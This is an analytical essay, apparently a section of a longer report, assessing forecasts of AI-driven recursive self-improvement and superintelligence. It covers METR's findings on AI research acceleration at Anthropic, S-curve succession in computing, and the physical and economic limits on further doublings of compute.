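In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind such forecasts are implausible. Rapid growth sustained over many doublings is rare, so he thinks anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. One reason for his doubt is that ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

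This finding is weaker evidence against acceleration than it first appears. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings, and transistor density doubled roughly 20 times over the same four decades or so. That works out to about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, close to Forethought's estimate of 5 for recent AI chips. If ideas for software became harder to find only at this rate, r would be far above 1. Until now, better chips have not automatically produced more chip researchers, which is why chip progress did not accelerate.

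Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a tenth of the research still took people or machines as long as before, research would become only ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Forethought's model applies only after AI can do all the work, so it is little help in estimating how long that last tenth will take.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it, as in chess. This objection applies more to the number of doublings needed than to their pace. In Forethought's model, a doubling of software can mean twice as many researchers of the same ability, which would still speed up the work. But if they duplicated much of each other's work, they would produce less than twice as much progress, and Forethought ignores this effect in its projections.

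Naam, the writer whose point about chemistry Gwern quotes, made a more empirical case in a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates the strength of this feedback loop at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where it would need 1 to sustain itself and more to run away. That is well below Forethought's range for r, which has a similar dividing line at 1.

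Naam's most useful evidence comes from OpenAI's researchers. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average for the period. METR's coding tests had suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could reach 80% on three-hour tasks, 12 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the two kinds of task differ.

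The flat trend is less informative than the gap, because researchers may give models harder tasks as the models improve. Still, an AI system that develops its successor alone would have to complete a long chain of such tasks. With an 86% chance of success on each task and nobody correcting its errors, it would complete ten independent tasks in a row only 22% of the time (0.86^10 ≈ 0.22). Naam also notes that Anthropic's figures show AI helping with or leading more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completing none autonomously.

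He does expect superhuman AI soon in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. But he doubts that success there will spread to everything else without a major conceptual breakthrough.

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

Two months later METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal test scores, training data and interviews. However, METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

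Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

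The acceleration itself is much more certain than how much of it AI caused. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate of about 80% and its warnings that the tests cover tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make a return to normal growth look like acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, reports that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

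Staff estimates are even less reliable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true of the whole company, we would expect progress to far more than double. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes disagreement within METR's team and quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that AI speeds up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

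The finding implies a rough growth rate, assuming that Anthropic's effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year and that each doubling still adds as much to the index as before. Growth 1.9 times as fast would then mean 7.4 doublings a year instead of 3.9. Training compute still supplied about 2.3 of these, so algorithms would have to supply the other 5.1, which means becoming about 34 times as efficient each year. At that pace, 20 doublings would take 2.7 years and 100 would take 13.5. These times already include the help from AI, so applying a further speedup would count it twice. The times would also be too short if newer training methods had raised the score gained from each doubling.

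A single doubling of the pace does not show that the feedback loop sustains itself. When a company starts to use AI throughout its research, progress speeds up once even if r is below 1, and it can slow again when the easiest improvements are gone. A pace that kept rising as AI took over more of the work would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in its conclusion.

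Mowshowitz goes further, saying that by what he calls a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year away from improving itself without people. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That is a fair reason to distrust cautious forecasts, but it isn't evidence of how long the acceleration will last.

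### Superintelligence by 2030

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Partly because of METR's findings, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He thinks automated research would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

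Patel's main argument starts from mathematics, where AI went within three years from unreliable addition of four-digit numbers to solving problems that had defeated leading mathematicians for decades. It solved them mostly through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, and it has shown little sign of inventing important new theories. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the purpose is largely to understand. Patel thinks it matters much less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model better. He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI researcher he knows argues that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

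One weakness of the comparison is that verifying a proof often takes little computing, but finding out whether a training method works on the largest models may take a very expensive experiment. A million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips to test their ideas. If small experiments predict the results of large ones as well as Forethought hopes, this may not slow them much. But Naam's figures are a reason for caution, because they come from actual AI research, the field where Patel expects AI to succeed next.

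Patel's date does not depend on a runaway loop. From July 2025 to the start of 2030, effective compute would double about 18 times at the steady 15-fold yearly rate, or about 32 times if it grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward (calculated from those rates). Eighteen doublings would be enough for the short-horizon target with a small margin, and 32 would come close to the 35 needed for the medium-horizon target with Aschenbrenner's margin. Patel's standard is also lower than Bostrom's, since matching the best expert in every field is less than being much smarter than all of them. His forecast holds only if today's faster pace continues for three more years and the required number of doublings is nearer 20 than 100.

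## How successive S-curves keep computing growing

A forecast that needs 20 or 100 more doublings depends on computing continuing to grow. Any single technology eventually levels off, so long-range forecasts usually rely on a new technology taking over before the old one stops improving.

### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes the law behind it: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. The formula is

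X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

where M is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint (the time when X reaches half the ceiling), and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is very close to M × e^(α(t − t0)). That is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling every 0.69/α years.

The table compares the two curves, using the early doubling time as the unit of time.

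| Doubling times from the midpoint | S-curve, share of ceiling | Exponential, share of ceiling | Doublings left on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 before | 0.10% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 5 before | 3.0% | 3.1% | 5 |
| 3 before | 11% | 12.5% | 3.2 |
| 1 before | 33% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Midpoint | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 3 after | 89% | 800% | 0.2 |

Nearly all of an S-curve's doublings come before the bend is visible. If a technology doubles 26 times on the way to its ceiling, the first 23 or so look exponential, and only one is left when it reaches half the ceiling. Modis gives the example of cumulative US oil production. An exponential fits it well from 1859 to 1951, when the total had reached about 20% of the ceiling he estimated.

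It is also hard to tell from the early part of the curve how high the ceiling is. Suppose two technologies start at 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of a million, about ten doublings higher. After five years they are at 31 and 32, after seven at 114 and 128, and after ten at 506 and 1,023. A forecaster whose measurements could be off by 10% would need about seven years to tell them apart. With measurements that could be off by a factor of two, it would take ten years, and by then the lower curve has reached half its ceiling.

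Modis's own work shows how much a fitted ceiling can depend on the period the data covers. The S-curve he fitted to the world's population in the twentieth century has growth already slowing, but the one he fitted to the population since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, about eight doublings above the population in 2000. He put the uncertainty of the second ceiling at up to 75% either way, which is much too small to cover the difference between the two fits.

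### Joining one curve to the next

A succession of S-curves can produce roughly exponential growth. In the following example, each technology doubles once a year while it is young. Each has a ceiling 1,024 times higher than the one before and reaches its midpoint 20 years later. Buyers choose whichever technology is best at the time.

| Year | First technology | Second technology | Third technology | Best available |
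|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | under 1 | 500 |
| 5 | 970 | 31 | under 1 | 970 |
| 10 | 999 | 999 | 1 | 999 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 31,000 | 31 | 31,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 512,000 | 1,000 | 512,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1,023,000 | 1,023,000 | 1,023,000 |

The best available technology doubles ten times in the first 20 years, but only once in the first decade. On a logarithmic graph covering a century, the growth looks like a staircase that stays close to a straight line. More overlap between the technologies, or smaller steps, would make it smoother.

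In this example, the second technology is 500 times worse than the first in year 0, so somebody has to pay for ten years of work on it before buyers have any reason to switch. If the second technology is ten years late, the best machines hardly improve in the meantime. If every successor is ten years late, the average doubling time rises from two years to three.

The successor also needs a higher ceiling, because

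doublings added by a new technology = log2(new ceiling / old ceiling)

A successor whose ceiling is only eight times higher adds three doublings, however early it arrives.

### Five paradigms in a century

In *One Half of an Argument*, an essay for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) lists five computing paradigms from the previous hundred years: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. He argues that the pressure to find a new paradigm grows as the limits of the current one become apparent. For example, engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still maintain the vacuum, and transistors replaced them.

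That makes four successful handovers, which is good evidence that such a succession can work. The pace rose over time. Gray's doubling times imply 10 doublings of performance per dollar in the 70 years from 1890 to 1960, 13 in the 30 years from 1955 to 1985, and 14 in the 14 years from 1985 to 1999.

Gray also divides the history differently. His first period covers three of Kurzweil's paradigms. His second includes separate transistors and early integrated circuits. His third begins when chips started to hold very large numbers of transistors, which Kurzweil doesn't count as the start of a new paradigm. The number of paradigms and the boundaries between them are partly a matter of choice.

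In 2001 Kurzweil expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits in ten to fifteen years and three-dimensional computing to come next. Manufacturers now stack some parts of their chips, but the chips are still integrated circuits. The fifth handover has not happened yet, partly because the old paradigm has lasted longer than he expected.

### How many doublings one paradigm supplies

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has about 208 billion, or 90 million times as many. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon, so counting only one of them removes a doubling. If each future paradigm also delivers about 26 doublings, 20 doublings would take one more paradigm and 100 would take about four.

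Other measures give very different yields. According to Denning and Lewis, the speed of the fastest computers rose by 12 orders of magnitude between 1965 and 2015, while Kurzweil's graph of computing since 1900 rises by 14 orders of magnitude in a century. They give a doubling time of 1.3 years for both, but the rise in Kurzweil's graph works out to a doubling about every 2.1 years. The yields in this table are calculated from these figures and Gray's.

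| Measure | Period | Doublings per paradigm | Paradigms for 20 doublings | Paradigms for 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the fastest computer | 1965–2015 | 40 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2024 | 26 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Kurzweil's graph, average of five paradigms | 1900–2000 | 9 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Gray's first period, average of three paradigms | 1890–1960 | 3 | 6 | 30 |

The first row counts the whole period as one paradigm and includes growth from using more chips and spending more money. The last two rows give reason to doubt the estimate of four paradigms, which assumes that every successor will match the integrated circuit, the most productive paradigm so far. With average paradigms, 100 doublings would take about eleven paradigms.

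Forecasts that count training compute require fewer new hardware paradigms than the table suggests. Training compute doubled 10.7 times in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled only two or three times in that period. Developers got most of the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer. An estimate of 20 doublings of training compute might therefore require no new hardware paradigm, if developers can keep funding the growth.

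### Chips, systems and markets

Denning and Lewis argue that chips, whole computers and computer markets have all grown exponentially because growth at each level depends on the others, and a bottleneck at any one level would hold back the rest.

Unlike most technologies, a chip can do twice as much with twice as many parts, because it consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts and its performance is the number of steps they carry out. To fit twice as many parts into the same area, engineers only have to shrink each one to 71% of its former length and width. In 1974 Robert Dennard's team at IBM worked out how to do this without increasing the power used per unit of area, which let chips run faster without overheating.

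That method eventually stopped working. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 3.5 billion in 2002, or 9.5 doublings, and then levelled off because faster chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers switched to putting several processors, called cores, on each chip, which kept operations per second growing. A forecaster could therefore conclude that the succession of S-curves had failed or that it had continued, depending on which of the two measures they used.

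At the level of the whole system, extra cores help only if the software can use them. Amdahl's law says that if a fraction p of a program has to run one step at a time, then n cores make it faster by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

With p at 10%, ten doublings of cores, from one to 1,024, make the program only 9.9 times faster, a gain of 3.3 doublings. But many programs apply the same steps to a large body of data, and their users can give them more data as the number of cores grows. Gustafson's law says that the work done in the same time then rises by a factor of p + (1 − p)n, where n is the number of cores. Here that factor is about 922, or 9.8 doublings. The new paradigm of many cores succeeded because people had problems that could use more data in this way.

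The third level is adoption. The number of people who use a new technology tends to follow a logistic curve, and companies try to move to the next technology as the current one approaches the midpoint of its curve. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so each new generation of chips needs a much larger market than the last to pay for it.

This account explains well how computing got past earlier obstacles. Denning and Lewis conclude that growth will probably continue for decades, but their conclusion rests on engineers' optimism that at least some of the alternatives to today's silicon will work. Their equations describe how a successor spreads once it exists, so they can't be used to predict whether one will emerge.

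### How much growth remains after the bend

Modis thinks little growth remains. He reckons that an exponential differs noticeably from an S-curve once it is 15% higher, which happens when the S-curve has reached about 13% of its ceiling. The S-curve can then grow by a factor of about seven, or just under three doublings. In his three examples (US oil, Moore's law and world population), he places the point where growth began to affect society seriously at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, which leaves a factor of 14 at most, or 3.8 doublings. If computing were at that point today, it could not double even 20 more times.

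The argument works only if computing is already at the bend, and the evidence for that is weak. Modis points out that an exponential has no natural "knee", because where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. He relies instead on the claim that a process below 10% of its ceiling cannot seriously affect society. Computing is a counterexample, because personal computers had already changed office work by 1991. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a chip then would have had less than a ten-thousandth of the transistors it has now.

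His forecast for Moore's law has also failed. He expected at most three more doublings after 2012, following Gordon Moore's estimate of three more generations. The 208 billion transistors of 2024 still fit the trend of doubling every two years that began in 1971, which implies about six doublings since 2012. Moore had expected this trend to end around 2015 and, according to Modis, Kurzweil expected it to end before 2020, so people on both sides of the argument underestimated how far it would go.

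His other forecasts had mixed results. The S-curve he fitted to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988 predicted a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, and the data followed the curve closely through the mid-1990s. But he thought American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and *Making AI Inevitable* puts it at about 92% today. Because each version of Microsoft Windows after Windows XP was replaced sooner, he estimated that Windows was more than two-thirds exhausted. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

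These failures do not affect Modis's other argument, that a succession of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve and level off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. There were only so many elements to find and routes worth building. Computing has physical limits too, so Modis is surely right that the succession ends somewhere. How many doublings are left depends on how far away those limits are, which we cannot infer from the shape of past growth. *Making AI Inevitable* reports that Kurzweil sees the dispute in much the same way, as a disagreement about how long the levelling off will take.

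### Selected data and stalled aircraft

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether exponential trends are real predictive models or a game of connect-the-dots with "an arbitrary selection of milestones and paradigm shifts". Kurzweil replied that adding more machines makes the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought some device from 1901 offered better price-performance than the devices of 2001.

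This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil invented the rise, though nobody seriously doubts that the rise happened. It does not show that the rise was a single smooth exponential, and Gray, using figures collected by Moravec and others, saw three different growth rates. It also does not address another selection effect. Computing attracts attention because new technologies kept replacing old ones, so anyone who studies only computing will overestimate how often that happens.

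Aircraft speed is a case where the succession stopped. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) describes three or four generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and there was not enough economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster. The first official speed record, set in 1906, was about 41 kilometres an hour, so the total increase works out to only 6.4 doublings.

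The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, flew at about twice that speed in 1967. The succession stopped because nobody invested in turning this faster technology into a practical aircraft.

Kurzweil attributes this to communication replacing much of the need for transport. That can't be the full explanation, because the number of airline passengers has grown enormously since the 1960s. People wanted more flights, but few would pay for faster ones. Buyers of computing, by contrast, have so far kept finding uses for more of it. Forecasting 100 doublings requires assuming that they will keep doing so through several more paradigms.

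### An S-curve fitted to AI's progress

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI's abilities might already be levelling off. They used METR's measure of how long a task an AI model can complete half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR had found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the results of 15 leading models and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

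Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of task length, while they fitted theirs to the length itself, which gives the newest models most of the weight. Missing a 150-minute result by 20% adds 900 to the total squared error, but missing a 4-minute result by 100% adds only 16. They acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair, and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They presented levelling off as a plausible alternative and did not claim to have proved it.

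New models departed from the simple curve almost at once. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the exponential trend on the day the paper appeared. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. METR estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so taking o3 as the midpoint implies a ceiling of roughly 220 minutes, or under four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 5 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as its tasks can measure reliably.

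A change in METR's tests does not explain this. The paper used results from 170 tasks, and METR tested the later models on a newer set of 228. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models with the new tasks, most of the new estimates fell within the previous confidence intervals.

The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, in which the AI works through a problem step by step before it answers. Ge and colleagues estimated that the first curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that the second would reach its midpoint in June 2026. This model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so the February releases could not refute it. METR's later study at Anthropic found scores rising faster than before, which is evidence against the model, but the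 study covered one company and used a different measure.

Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each component levels off, and then stops growing. The proof assumes a fixed number of components, whereas Kurzweil argues that new ones keep arriving. It therefore does not refute him, but it shows that growth would eventually end if new components stopped arriving. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that predicting whether another breakthrough is coming requires knowledge of the field. A later version for the ICML 2026 conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still claims that the midpoint has passed.

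Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. AI models kept to the trend even after each doubling became harder, which makes an early levelling off look less likely.

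### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander uses the paper as his main example of a common mistake. He agrees that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but argues that this does not mean it will do so just when someone analyses it. His other examples are official forecasts of birth rates and solar power, which for years predicted that a steady trend was about to flatten. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts succeed, as Modis's AIDS forecast did.

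For people who do not trust any detailed model of AI progress, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that an observer who comes across a process at a random moment is unlikely to arrive just before it ends. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another y years is

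T / (T + y)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T seven years. The trend then has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. By the same formula, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the trend has a 58% chance of lasting long enough for 20 more doublings and a 21% chance of lasting long enough for 100.

These figures depend heavily on the starting date, and a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing it. Alexander's version of the rule counts T from the last time the trend changed shape. METR and Epoch AI both found signs that progress sped up in 2024, which would make T less than two years in May 2026 and the chance of 20 more doublings only about 25%.

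The rule also ignores anything that wears out or runs short. It would give a 90-year-old an even chance of living to 180. AI progress depends partly on spending that grows every year, and each year of growth brings that spending closer to the limit of what investors can afford. Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance, and says he doesn't know what the distribution behind it would mean for AI. The rule is a useful reply to someone who says the trend must end soon without saying why, but it is a very weak basis for counting on 100 doublings.

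### Successive methods within AI

AI may have its own succession of methods. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries behind today's systems: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and longer reasoning in 2024. The last few correspond roughly to three sources of improvement: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text; reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers; and longer reasoning, which lets it use more computing on each question.

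The timing fits the pattern of one S-curve following another. The speedup that Epoch AI found seems to have come from reasoning models, which arrived as gains from pretraining were slowing, if Ge and colleagues are right that the slowdown had begun by late 2024. But their date is based on very few models, and it assumes the S-curve shape that it is supposed to support.

But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both build on a pretrained model instead of replacing it, whereas a computer built from transistors needs no vacuum tubes. If pretraining stopped improving, the later methods would have to start from a model that was no longer getting better. This is why Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities together.

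A new method can also use up its early growth quickly. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and the rest for pretraining. It can double the compute for reinforcement learning about 6.6 times before it matches pretraining, and this adds only about one doubling to total training compute. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total unless it takes compute away from pretraining. Much of the early growth would therefore come from catching up with pretraining, even though the gains would look like a new exponential.

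The gaps between the discoveries on Alexander's list have shrunk from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. Kurzweil would take this as a sign of acceleration. Modis's rule, that steps get shorter as a larger S-curve nears its ceiling, would imply that the whole process is more than 97% complete. Lanier's complaint applies here too, because a list with different milestones would have different gaps.

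## How many doublings physics and money allow

Hutter separates two kinds of growth in computing. Inward growth turns a fixed amount of matter into better computers, until it becomes "computronium", the best computer that matter can form. Outward growth turns more matter into computers of the same quality, until none is left within reach. Computing now grows in both ways, because chips improve and companies buy more of them. How far inward growth can go depends mainly on the energy each operation takes. Outward growth depends on money, electricity and factories, which will run short long before matter does.

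### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A computer's speed equals the power it uses multiplied by the operations it performs per joule. Physics limits the second factor through Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer of IBM published in 1961. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of the other three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. As the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the lost information has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Each erased bit releases at least

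k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

To compare a chip with this limit, a forecaster has to assume how many bits each floating-point operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, reasons that an operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result and so erases at least 8 bits. It rounds this up to 10, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips reach about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so they are 21.5 doublings short (arithmetic).

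Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. If each operation erases 20 bits, by the same reasoning, the H100 is about 24 doublings short of the limit. That overstates the gap, because a real circuit also erases its intermediate results. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard as much as one bit per gate. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand gates, and if each gate erases a bit, the gap shrinks to 18 doublings (arithmetic).

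*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* predicted that processors would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, based on efficiency that had doubled every 1.57 years since 1946. The pace has since slowed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware has recently become roughly 40% more efficient each year, which means efficiency doubles about every two years. At that rate, 24 doublings would take nearly 50 years.

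### The limit for conventional chips

Conventional chips will stop improving well before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far they can go. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. The estimate adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

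energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here C is the wires' capacitance per metre, L their average length, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage.

They gave each quantity a range. A switch takes between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because a bit stored with less energy would be too unreliable. A 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts. The energy lost in wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the lowest value would cut that loss about 50-fold.

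Combining the ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for the limit. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy, so the equivalent limit is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. This is 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 5 to 10 doublings (our calculation).

Even 7.7 doublings may be too many for a working data centre. The estimate counts only the short wires inside the unit that does the arithmetic, but an AI chip also uses energy to fetch data from memory. Fetching one bit takes about 5 picojoules, while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. Epoch AI found that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the computing, account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres. If nothing else in the data centre became more efficient, even GPUs that used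 no power would raise its computing per joule by only 0.7 of a doubling.

The limit on energy efficiency also limits how far the price of computing can fall. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu put an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If chips became free and reached the 207-fold efficiency limit, while electricity stayed at the same price, the same computing would cost about $15 instead of $33,000, which works out to 11 doublings in price-performance. Conventional chips can't go beyond that without cheaper electricity.

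### The limit for one kilogram

Landauer's principle applies only to operations that erase information. Lloyd derived a different limit, on speed, that applies to every computer. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least a certain time to change into a clearly different state, and a logical operation requires such a change. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E / (πħ)

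operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one slows down in proportion.

If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, E would be 9 × 10^16 joules and the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. That is 119 doublings above a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second (arithmetic). But Lloyd counts single logical operations, and a 16-bit multiplication takes roughly a thousand of them, so about 109 doublings is a fairer figure.

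No known machine could survive the conditions. The computer would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors and getting rid of the resulting heat would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is much lower. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of matter stored one bit and changed it 10^15 times a second, the total would be about 10^40 operations a second, or 83 doublings above 10^15. If each of those operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth (arithmetic). Heat would therefore limit such a machine long before the quantum limit did, unless almost none of its operations erased a bit.

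A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, takes gravity into account and lowers Lloyd's limits by a factor of a thousand (10 doublings) for parallel computing and a billion (30 doublings) for serial computing. Engineers may never come close to any of these limits.

### How much money could buy

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or 120,000 times the cost of a $1 billion training run. That is 16.9 doublings, which confirms the common figure of 17, but nobody could spend the whole world's income on one AI model. Spending one per cent of it, $1.2 trillion, allows about 10 doublings.

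One per cent of GDP is already a large share for a single technology. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Three more doublings would bring it to 11%. By the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were also on course to be investing more than their operations brought in, which would force them to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Based on a study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

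The growth forecast by 2030 would use up much of the 10 available doublings. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimated that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and 1,000 times the computing of the largest models of 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an earlier Epoch AI projection, in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and uses 9 gigawatts. A single training run would account for only part of that cost. If the machine lasts five years and a run takes three months, the run's share is about $10 billion, which is only 3.3 doublings above $1 billion (arithmetic).

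Spending can also grow as labs take a larger share of existing computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will do this over the next few years, but argues that further growth would then require an economic transformation in which AI generates enough revenue to pay for its own expansion.

### Electricity and chips up to 2030

AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That was nearly 1% of the world's average electricity generation of about 3,500 gigawatts. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that AI chips used only 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and thought their share could grow 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. Growing from 30 gigawatts to that share would take only a 12- to 35-fold increase, or 3.5 to 5 doublings. Epoch's figure measures capacity and Forethought's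 measures use, so the two are not quite comparable, but much of the growth Forethought thought possible has probably already happened.

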